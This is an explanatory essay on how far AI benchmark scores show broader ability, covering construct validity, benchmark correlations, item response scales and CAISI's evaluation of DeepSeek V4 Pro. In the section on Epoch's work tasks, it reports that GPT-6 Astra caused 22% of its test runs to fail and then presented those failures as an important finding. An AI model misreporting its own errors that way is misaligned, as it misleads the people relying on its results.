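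Later work mostly agrees. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before this training and about 88% of the time after it. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

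Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reached a similar result with another method. They first trained each model on one problem with a known answer. The model then attempted each test question many times and was rewarded for answers that matched its most common one, without ever seeing the correct answers. After this training, the average lead of 27 points that specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had held over their base model almost disappeared. The version distilled from R1 stayed ahead, which suggests that it had learned more than the format of the test. To check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, with nearly the same results.

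Equal preparation has limits too. The evaluator has to be able to train the models, which rules out most closed ones, and the main studies used models that are small by current standards. Scores also depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel found that one model's MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16% depending on which 1,000 examples they used for ordinary fine-tuning. And if one model has memorised the test's answers, practice on different questions won't give the other model the same advantage.

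Unlike the original score, the result estimates how well each model could do after the same training for the test, which helps in comparing pre-training methods or choosing a model to adapt. But someone who plans to use a model as released still benefits from the training its developer gave it for the test, if their work resembles the test.

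## What one exam says about wider ability

If two developers prepared their models equally for AIME and the scores tie, the models are about equally good at AIME problems. Most people want to know whether the models are equally good at something broader, such as mathematics or reasoning in general, and that requires evidence that AIME scores track the broader ability. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and personality tests. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports a claim about something nobody can observe directly.

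### Evidence that a test measures an ability

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Four of them matter most for the claim that AIME measures mathematical ability:

- *Content.* The questions should cover all the important parts of the ability. AIME covers competition topics and accepts only whole-number answers, so it leaves out proofs.
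- *Prediction.* Scores should forecast how models do on later work, such as checking an engineer's calculations.
- *Convergence.* Models that do well on AIME should also do well on other mathematics tests.
- *Discrimination.* AIME scores should agree less closely with tests of other abilities. If AIME ranked models exactly as a history quiz does, it would be measuring something the two tests share.

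AIME contestants can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such problems wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

A test can be valid for one claim and not for another. The reviewers consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but they want more evidence before anyone treats its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

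Benchmark designers often don't provide such evidence. Bean's team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% took some of their questions from whatever source was convenient. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared the new benchmark with similar ones. The percentages are imprecise because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also excludes tests that companies publish outside conferences, including some that developers now cite most.

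### VibeThinker-3B's scores

VibeThinker-3B, the small model that tied with DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME 2026, shows how far one exam can mislead. The Chinese company Sina Weibo released it in June 2026. Xu and colleagues also report its scores on other tests, in per cent:

| Test | What it covers | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 94.3 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
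| HMMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 89.3 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Olympiad-level problems with short answers | 76.4 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 80.2 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | Harder programming problems | 38.6 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 70.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 74.5 | 60.7 | 70.4 |

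VibeThinker is nearly level with DeepSeek V3.2 on the first four tests, but 12 points behind it on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3 Pro leads on every mathematics test in the table except AIME 2026, and even AIME gives a different result in a different year. On the 2025 exam Gemini scored 96.0 and VibeThinker 91.4. (VibeThinker's scores here are for single answers, without voting or self-checking.)

The developers trained the model mainly for problems whose answers a program can check. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba model for programming, and fine-tuned it on solutions written by stronger models. In a second round they kept only long solutions to hard problems, discarding any problem that their previous model got right more than a quarter of the time. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, in that order, and added a final stage for following instructions.

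VibeThinker probably took much less compute than its rivals. If Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens to train its base model, that training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. The later training and the models that wrote the solutions add an unknown amount. Raschka notes in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the developers don't disclose their total chip-hours.

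### A test on fresh programming problems

Memorised questions could explain why the model scored so well in one narrow area, so Xu and colleagues also tested it on eight recent contests from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The contests took place between 25 April and 31 May 2026 and had four problems each. The model made four independent attempts at every problem, and 123 of its 128 programs passed all the hidden tests. The count was 122 for GPT-5.2, 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

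This is good evidence against simple memorisation, since the problems were only weeks old when the report appeared on 15 June. It is weaker evidence that VibeThinker programs as well as GPT-5.2. There were only 32 different problems, and two of the contests were so easy that none of the 14 models failed more than two of its 16 attempts. Four of VibeThinker's five failures came in a single contest where seven other models also failed exactly four times, so all eight probably failed the same hard problem.

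Results on contest problems also can't be extended to software engineering. VibeThinker passed 12 more tests than Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus can also work through a large code repository with tools, as its results on SWE-bench Verified show. Raschka reports that, according to VibeThinker's model card, the developers did not train the model to call tools or program as an agent.

### Does checkable reasoning need fewer parameters?

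Xu and colleagues explain VibeThinker's uneven scores with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. To solve a competition problem, a model has to search for an approach, satisfy the constraints, detect errors and combine steps. The same few procedures work on thousands of problems, so a small model has room for them. Knowing the boiling point of one compound, however, doesn't help much with the next, and each fact takes up some of the model's capacity. On this view, a small model can catch up with large ones in mathematics and programming but not in broad knowledge. The developers don't claim that VibeThinker matches leading models in general.

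DeepSeek's distilled R1 models offer some support for the hypothesis. The student with 7 billion parameters lost more on GPQA Diamond, a science test, than on AIME, a mathematics exam. It kept about 70% of R1's score on both, but guessing alone earns 25% on GPQA, and the student kept only 52% of R1's advantage over guessing (24.1 points out of 46.5). However, DeepSeek built that student from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which would produce the same pattern even if the hypothesis were false.

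Two results in VibeThinker's own comparison table pose difficulties for the hypothesis. Qwen3.5-4B, a model of nearly the same size, scored 76.2 on GPQA Diamond, six points above VibeThinker, and 84.0 on AIME 2026, ten points below it. A model this small evidently has room for more science than VibeThinker learned, so VibeThinker's low GPQA score must come partly from how its developers trained it. VibeThinker also trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 10 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 20 on OJBench, even though a program can check those answers too.

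A defender of the hypothesis could reply that harder programming problems require knowledge of more algorithms. That may be right, but the defender needs a way to measure how much knowledge a task requires before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, any task on which small models do badly can count as a knowledge task.

A better test would apply one training recipe to base models of several sizes, all pre-trained on the same data. If the hypothesis is right, mathematics scores should level off at a smaller size than science scores. Xu and colleagues studied only one size. Raschka also notes that they didn't run controlled tests of every training stage, so nobody can tell how much each stage contributed to the result.

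### How closely benchmarks agree

VibeThinker is unusual because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database of results. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

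In these figures, scores on two mathematics tests correlate strongly, but scores on a mathematics test and a coding test correlate almost as strongly. Much of the difference between models on either kind of test therefore can't be specific to its subject.

The high correlations also depend on comparing very different models. Some of Epoch AI's benchmarks cover models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to those released in late 2025, and nearly any test would rank these in the right order. The models people want to compare are usually much closer in ability.

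In *Reasoning is topologically simple*, Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026) ran 48 open-weight models on thirty AIME 2026 problems to study the structure of the models' reasoning text. They list each model's score beside its value on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.59, and it falls to 0.39 without the eight models that have the lowest index values.

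Eleven of the 48 models solved exactly 28 AIME problems, but their index values range from 143.3 for Qwen 3.6 Flash to 157.4 for Kimi K3. That 14.1-point range is about 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and GPT-5, from 2025, whose values Epoch AI fixes at 130 and 150. GLM-5.3 has the second-highest index value of the 48 but solved 23 problems, one fewer than gpt-oss-20b, which has the second-lowest index value.

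Part of this disagreement is noise. The exam has only thirty problems, and some of the low scores, such as DeepSeek-V3.1's nine, may come from the set-up. AIME is also too easy to separate most of the models, because 31 of the 48 solved between 27 and 29 problems.

### Is there one general ability?

The correlations might exist because models have a single general ability that raises all their scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for one with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum uncorrelated with the first that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation and gave a positive weight to every benchmark listed, from science questions to programming and games.

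The second component was much weaker and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. The analysis filled gaps in the data using the scores of similar models, which may make the general component look stronger than it is.

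The analysis describes two ways a general component could arise, only one of which involves a general ability. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want models that can do many things. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries are stronger evidence, though that training might also improve other skills.

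Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* when they predicted each model's scores from a single number for its general ability. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Model size is another possible source of the correlations. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed open models' scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, but Kearns argues that it largely stands in for size. A statistical model that accounted for size and for the curved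 relation between ability and score instead found two factors of similar weight and a smaller third. So size explains a good part of the agreement between tasks, though a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial.

### Why the correlation can fail for a specialist

Size and broad training data improve mathematics and science scores together, so among ordinary models a high AIME score is a good sign of scientific knowledge, even though the exam includes no science. The correlation measured on those models does not apply to a model whose developer raised its AIME score by training it mostly on mathematics and programming.

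Xu and colleagues list six models besides VibeThinker with AIME 2026 scores between 93 and 96. Their scores on GPQA Diamond range from 80.1 to 90.4 and average 85.6. Anyone predicting VibeThinker's GPQA score from its AIME score and these six models would have guessed about 86. It scored 70.2, about four standard deviations below their average. Six models are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably, but VibeThinker clearly doesn't belong to the same population.

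Specialists like VibeThinker may be rare, and it is reasonable to rely on the correlation for a flagship model that a company sells for every purpose. But people notice a tie when one model took far more compute than the other, and narrow training is one of the least compute-intensive ways to produce such a tie. Specialists will therefore be more common among surprising ties than among models in general.

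### How much one score tells us

Even when a model is not a specialist, one exam leaves a lot of uncertainty about its wider ability. Suppose that ability and exam scores both follow a bell curve across models, with a correlation r between them. Among models with the same exam score, the standard deviation of ability is

remaining spread = original spread × √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.8, knowing the score reduces the spread in ability to √(1 − 0.64) = √0.36 = 0.6 of its original value, a reduction of only 40%.

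On an ability scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores one standard deviation above average on the exam has an expected ability of 108 (100 + 0.8 × 10), with a standard deviation of 6. Its ability has a 95% chance of lying between about 96 and 120, so it could still be below average.

For two models that tie on the exam, both abilities are uncertain. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 6 × √2 ≈ 8.5 points. There is a 24% chance that they are more than 10 points apart, compared with 48% for two models picked at random. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

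| Correlation between exam and ability | Original spread that remains (%) | Chance that tied models differ by more than 10 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for a benchmark across a broad set of models. Ho and colleagues tested how well benchmarks predict a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. The median benchmark accounted for 62% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79. The remaining standard deviation was √0.38, or about 62%, of the original. Their combined scale accounted for 85% of the variance, which leaves about 39% of the standard deviation.

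More exams help only if their errors have different causes. If four exams each have a correlation of 0.8 with ability and their errors are independent, the unexplained spread in ability falls from 60% with one exam to 35% with all four. Four mathematics exams would reduce it less, because a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its general ability will score too high on all of them. If the four exams share half of their error variance, 51% of the spread remains, and adding more mathematics exams could never bring it below 47%.

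## Broader evaluation of models that tie on an exam

When two models tie on an exam, evaluators can give them more tests and combine the results into one score. How useful that score is depends on which tests it includes, and two evaluators who choose different tests can reach very different conclusions about the same two models.

### How much more tests help

In 1910 the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for how much a test improves when it gets longer. It works for averages of AI benchmarks too. Suppose that any two of the tests have a correlation of r across models, and that every test's scores have a variance of 1. A share r of each test's variance then comes from whatever the tests have in common, and the remaining 1 − r is peculiar to that test. Averaging k tests leaves the common part as it is and divides the peculiar part by k. The reliability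 of the average is the common part's share of the total:

reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.6, reliability is 0.6 for one test, 0.75 for two, 0.88 for five and 0.94 for ten. The second test adds 0.15, and the next eight together add only 0.19.

A tie on the average of several tests is much stronger evidence that two models have similar ability than a tie on one test. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance that two models differ in ability by more than 10 points is 26% when they tie on one such test and 4% when they tie on the average of five.

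Tests of a single subject help less, because they share errors. If five mathematics contests correlate at 0.8 with each other but at 0.6 with tests of other subjects, then 60% of the variance in a contest score comes from general ability, 20% from mathematical ability in particular, and 20% from the individual contest. Averaging the five contests shrinks only the last part, from 0.2 to 0.04, so general ability accounts for 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.04), or 71%, of the variance in the average. With five tests from five subjects, it would account for 88%. Adding more mathematics contests could never raise general ability's share above 75%, which two tests from different subjects reach.

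Putting the correlation of 0.8 into the formula gives a reliability of 0.95 for the five contests. This is correct for mathematical ability but much too high for general ability.

Epoch AI's median correlations are 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. With these values, the result is 82% for five similar tests and 91% for five different ones, a smaller difference.

### Putting different tests on one scale

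A plain average has other problems. Models have often taken different tests, so their averages aren't comparable, and a three-point gap between 96% and 99% counts the same as one between 50% and 53%. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with both. CAISI uses its simplest form, the one-parameter model:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its capability is one unit higher and 95% if it is three units higher. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7.

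Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties beforehand, so a program estimates both by finding the values that best fit a table of which model solved which task. Tasks that only the strongest models solve get a high difficulty, and models that solve those tasks get a high capability.

The "one parameter" is difficulty, the only property that can vary between tasks. The one-parameter model therefore assumes that every task is equally good at separating strong AI models from weak ones, which is false for some tasks, such as one with a faulty marking script. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicted results well. If every AI model had attempted every task, it would rank them in the same order as a weighted average of their scores. It is more useful than the average when some results are missing, and it expresses score gaps near the ceiling as differences in odds.

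The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a related method, which Ho and colleagues developed. Results on individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks, so they work with each model's average score on each benchmark:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra parameter α_b is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, models go from solving almost none to solving almost all of them within a narrow range of capability, so the slope is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a gentle slope.

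The method can compare models that never took the same test. As an invented example, suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 2, and model Z scored 95% on the old test and 27% on the new one. Those scores correspond to log-odds of about 3 and −1. The difference is 4, so with a slope of 2, the new test is two units harder. Now suppose model X took only the old test and scored 88%, and model Y took only the new one and scored 27%. X's log-odds are about 2, so its capability is one unit above the old test's difficulty. Y's are about −1, so its capability is half a unit below the new test's difficulty, and therefore 1.5 units above the old test's. Y is more capable than X, although it scored 61 points lower.

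Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they used WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to set both. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained 81% of the variance on average.

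The index has the same faults as its data. Many of the scores come from outside sources that ran different models in different harnesses. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any questions. The index therefore gives more weight to the subjects that benchmark designers prefer to test.

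### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows how much a broad set of tests can change the verdict on a tie. It used nine tests in five areas. Two were closed to developers. PortBench, which CAISI built, requires a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, and the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking challenges, and FrontierScience has science problems at olympiad and doctoral level. The scores are in per cent, except in the last row:

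| Area | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS mock AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
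| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Combined score (points) | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on PUMaC, a university-run mathematics contest, but trailed it by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ran only some of the hacking challenges and used the item response model to estimate the rest of V4 Pro's hacking score.

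V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-5.5 scored only three points lower. The more likely explanation is that PortBench better separates the strongest models from the rest, not that V4 Pro was trained for public tests. Two American models, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, also dropped by 32 and 19 points, so training for public tests would explain the pattern only if their developers had also prepared them heavily for SWE-bench.

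On CAISI's scale, every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by three. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points therefore means

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. On a task where GPT-5.5's chances are even, V4 Pro would succeed 7% of the time. CAISI gives each of the two scores a margin of 28 points at the 95% level. If the errors are independent, the lead is between about 420 and 500 points, and the ratio between 10 and 16.

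No pair of scores in the table seems to show a gap that large, apart from the mock AIME, where a score of 100% makes the odds infinite. The odds ratio is 4.5 on PortBench, 4.4 on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.2 on the hacking test. The ratio of 12.5 applies to a single task, and averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty makes it look smaller. For example, if V4 Pro solves 93% of the easy half of a benchmark and 7% of the hard half, GPT-5.5, with 12.5 times the odds on each task, would solve 99% and 50%. The averages are then 50% and 75%, an odds ratio of only three.

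CAISI compared its results with those in DeepSeek's technical report. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Faulty testing probably doesn't explain the difference, because CAISI ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA Diamond. The three tests with the widest gaps (PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges) weren't in DeepSeek's report. An audit of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models trail by more on private tests than on public ones.

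There is good reason to question the eight-month figure, because outsiders can't inspect PortBench's tasks or marking, and CAISI had published only a short description of the benchmark. But the result doesn't depend on PortBench alone. V4 Pro fell almost as far behind GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, which was made by the ARC Prize Foundation rather than CAISI.

CAISI is also part of the US government, which has an interest in American companies staying ahead of Chinese ones, and its headline finding is how far a Chinese model lags. But it also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the nearest American model on most tests, which would be surprising from an evaluator that only wanted to make DeepSeek look bad.

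The weights are harder to defend, because no set of weights is correct for everyone. CAISI weighted the five areas equally and split each area's weight equally among its benchmarks. Judging by the nine tests in the table, the hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2 would each count for 20% of the total, and each mathematics contest for less than 7%. The three tests missing from DeepSeek's report would make up half the total. In a simple weighted average of the percentages, with the five areas counted equally, Opus 4.6 scores 71% and V4 Pro 63%. If only mathematics and science counted, half each, V4 Pro would be slightly ahead, at 89% to 88%. GPT-5.5 comes first either way, so V4 Pro's deficit to the best model depends less on the weights than its deficit to Opus does.

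In response to the suspicion that it picked tests that suit American models, CAISI says it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. For five of the nine tests, it refers readers to its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models, so it can't have picked those after seeing V4 Pro's scores. The three tests with the widest gaps are not among those five, so readers have to take CAISI's word that it chose them in advance. A suite fixed in advance can still favour one side if its designers know which skills each side has worked on. The commitment also doesn't settle how much weight cybersecurity should have relative to mathematics.

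### Models that tie on an index

A broad index can reveal differences between models, but it can also miss some. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI also tests models on work that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on this work, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

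Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round of these tests, from October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, along with about as much background as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help. Epoch AI scored the work by the share of rubric items it met. The rubric listed the requirements that an employee's work would have to satisfy.

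In the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on the work tasks, although GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the index (169 to 166). In November, their successors tied on the index but performed differently on the work tasks.

With only eleven tasks, the 17-point gap could be partly due to chance. If the November round was about the same size and the gap between the models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be 6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be 9 points, and the evidence would be borderline.

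Most benchmarks contain tasks that a program or a short answer key can mark, but Epoch AI's tasks often can't be marked that way. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that takes judgement. The models also made mistakes that few benchmarks would penalise. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read.

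Whether 17 points matter depends on how the work will be used. None of the six models in November met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task, so the two leaders are tied at zero for an employer who wants to hand over whole tasks. An employer who plans to have someone correct the drafts would probably have less to correct with Fable 5.2. The zero also partly reflects how Epoch AI picks tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and staff had begun to use models for that step.

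The Remote Labor Index applies the all-or-nothing standard to paid work. It measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as design and video. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error of that 20-point gap is about four points, so the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

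Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also shared first place on Epoch's index in October, at 169 each, so they tied on both that index and paid work. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out the week after Anthropic's announcement, had no Remote Labor Index score, so we can't use the Remote Labor Index to check the gap that Epoch AI found between the two newest models. Anthropic also had a product to sell, and it chose which results to publish.

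### Scores for separate subjects

Epoch AI breaks its index down by subject, which shows some differences between models that the overall score doesn't. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks, a record at the time, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who chose a programming assistant by overall score would have picked GPT-6 Astra, the weaker of the two at programming.

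Lee's overall figures for these models are two or three points lower than Mantell and Stewart's for late October. Epoch AI keeps adding results, and each new fit can change the scores of models already on the scale. When two models are only a few points apart, a reader should take both scores from the same date.

Subject scores are based on fewer tests than the overall index, so they are less certain. Mantell and Stewart warn of this in Epoch's cybersecurity index, where some models' scores come from only a few tests.

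Other evaluators' results for the newest models show how much the choice of tasks matters. GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in eleven areas, from chip design to law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but reports that it is poor at software engineering. So GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 on GDPx, roughly ties with it on Epoch's index, and loses to it on Epoch's work tasks. These results are compatible because each set of tasks measures a different mixture of skills. GDPx's results for single areas are also noisy, since each area has fewer than 20 tasks on average. If graders mark the tasks pass or fail, the score of a model that solves half the tasks in an area has a standard error of about 11 points.

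A new version of a model can improve at some skills and get worse at others. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On its test of factual knowledge, accuracy rose by four points, and the hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, fell from 92% to 51%. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks with thousands of files, the new model scored about 90 points higher on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a 90-point lead means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. But the new model presented its work less well than GPT-5.6 Sol, which still led all models on presentation. A company that sends finished reports to clients might reasonably have kept the older model.

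### Choosing tests for a purpose

An index maker has to decide what to include without knowing what any particular reader needs. Kan and colleagues expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields, so they criticise benchmarks that pick industries by their share of the economy. Their own index, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate. That suits their aim of tracking the most advanced models, but it would make GDPx a poor guide for a city council that wants help with planning applications. Ho and colleagues suggest that users of their method choose their own benchmarks, or give more weight to the ones they find reliable and relevant.

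1. Write down the decision and the work it concerns before looking at any scores. List the kinds of task involved and how much each one matters. The share of working hours is a reasonable start, but a rare task can deserve a large weight if failing at it is expensive.

2. For each kind of task, find at least two tests from different makers, including one that developers couldn't have trained on. With only one test, any fault in it becomes a fault in the whole category. CAISI's suite has this weakness in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning.

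3. Drop tests that are too easy or too hard to separate the models. SpireClimb, Epoch AI's benchmark based on the strategy game Slay the Spire, shows how much difficulty matters. The best models win over 90% of games at the basic setting. At the hardest one, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models win almost none.

4. Divide the weight among the kinds of task first, and only then among the tests within each kind. Adding a third mathematics contest then makes the estimate of mathematical ability more precise without making mathematics count for more.

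5. Run the models with the tools, token limits and number of attempts they will have in use, and score what the user needs. If nobody will check the work, count finished tasks. If someone will revise it, the share of requirements met is more informative.

6. Set a minimum for any skill that others can't make up for. In an average, excellent mathematics can cancel out a high rate of invented facts, which would be unacceptable in a service that gives medical information.

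7. Calculate the result again with other reasonable weights, and with each test left out in turn. If the order of the models changes, the tests haven't settled which is better for this purpose.

Suppose a software company uses CAISI's table to choose between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro, and gives software tests 70% of the weight and cybersecurity 30%. Opus 4.6 averages 62% and V4 Pro 51%. Opus leads on all three relevant tests, so it would rank first under any set of positive weights.

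A company that offers tutoring in science and mathematics would reach a different conclusion from the same table. V4 Pro leads on four of the five relevant tests, but never by more than five points, and its average lead is less than two points when the two subjects are weighted equally. Scores on several of these tests are also close to the maximum. The company could look for harder tests, but if its pupils' questions are no harder than the ones on these tests, it can treat the models as equal and choose by price.

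Someone comparing developers' training methods has no customer workload to determine how much each area of the evaluation should count. Weighting broad areas equally is a sensible default, as long as each area's score is also reported separately, because a method may save a great deal of compute in mathematics and none in factual knowledge. Two models should count as equally capable in a calculation of compute savings only if their scores differ by no more than a margin chosen beforehand in every area the claim covers.

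## Estimating efficiency gains from matched scores

When two models tie and one took less compute, the ratio of their compute figures is a first estimate of how much more efficient the newer training recipe is. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain:

G = C_old(S) / C_new(S)

Here C_old(S) and C_new(S) are the amounts of training compute with which the older and newer recipes reach the score S. To compare gains over different periods, researchers convert them to an annual rate:

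g = G^(12/m)

where m is the number of months between the two models. A fourfold gain over two years is a twofold gain per year. At an annual rate of 3, the compute required for a given score halves every 7.6 months, and at a rate of 10 it halves every 3.6 months.

### Why one pair of models is not enough

R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview. If R1 took a tenth of the compute, the annual efficiency gain would be 10^(12/4.3), or about 600-fold. At that rate, a developer could have matched R1 a year later with 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train a model with one billion parameters on one trillion tokens. The estimates of o1's compute are consistent with reductions from 2.5-fold to 19-fold, so the annual gain could be anywhere from 13-fold to 3,700-fold.

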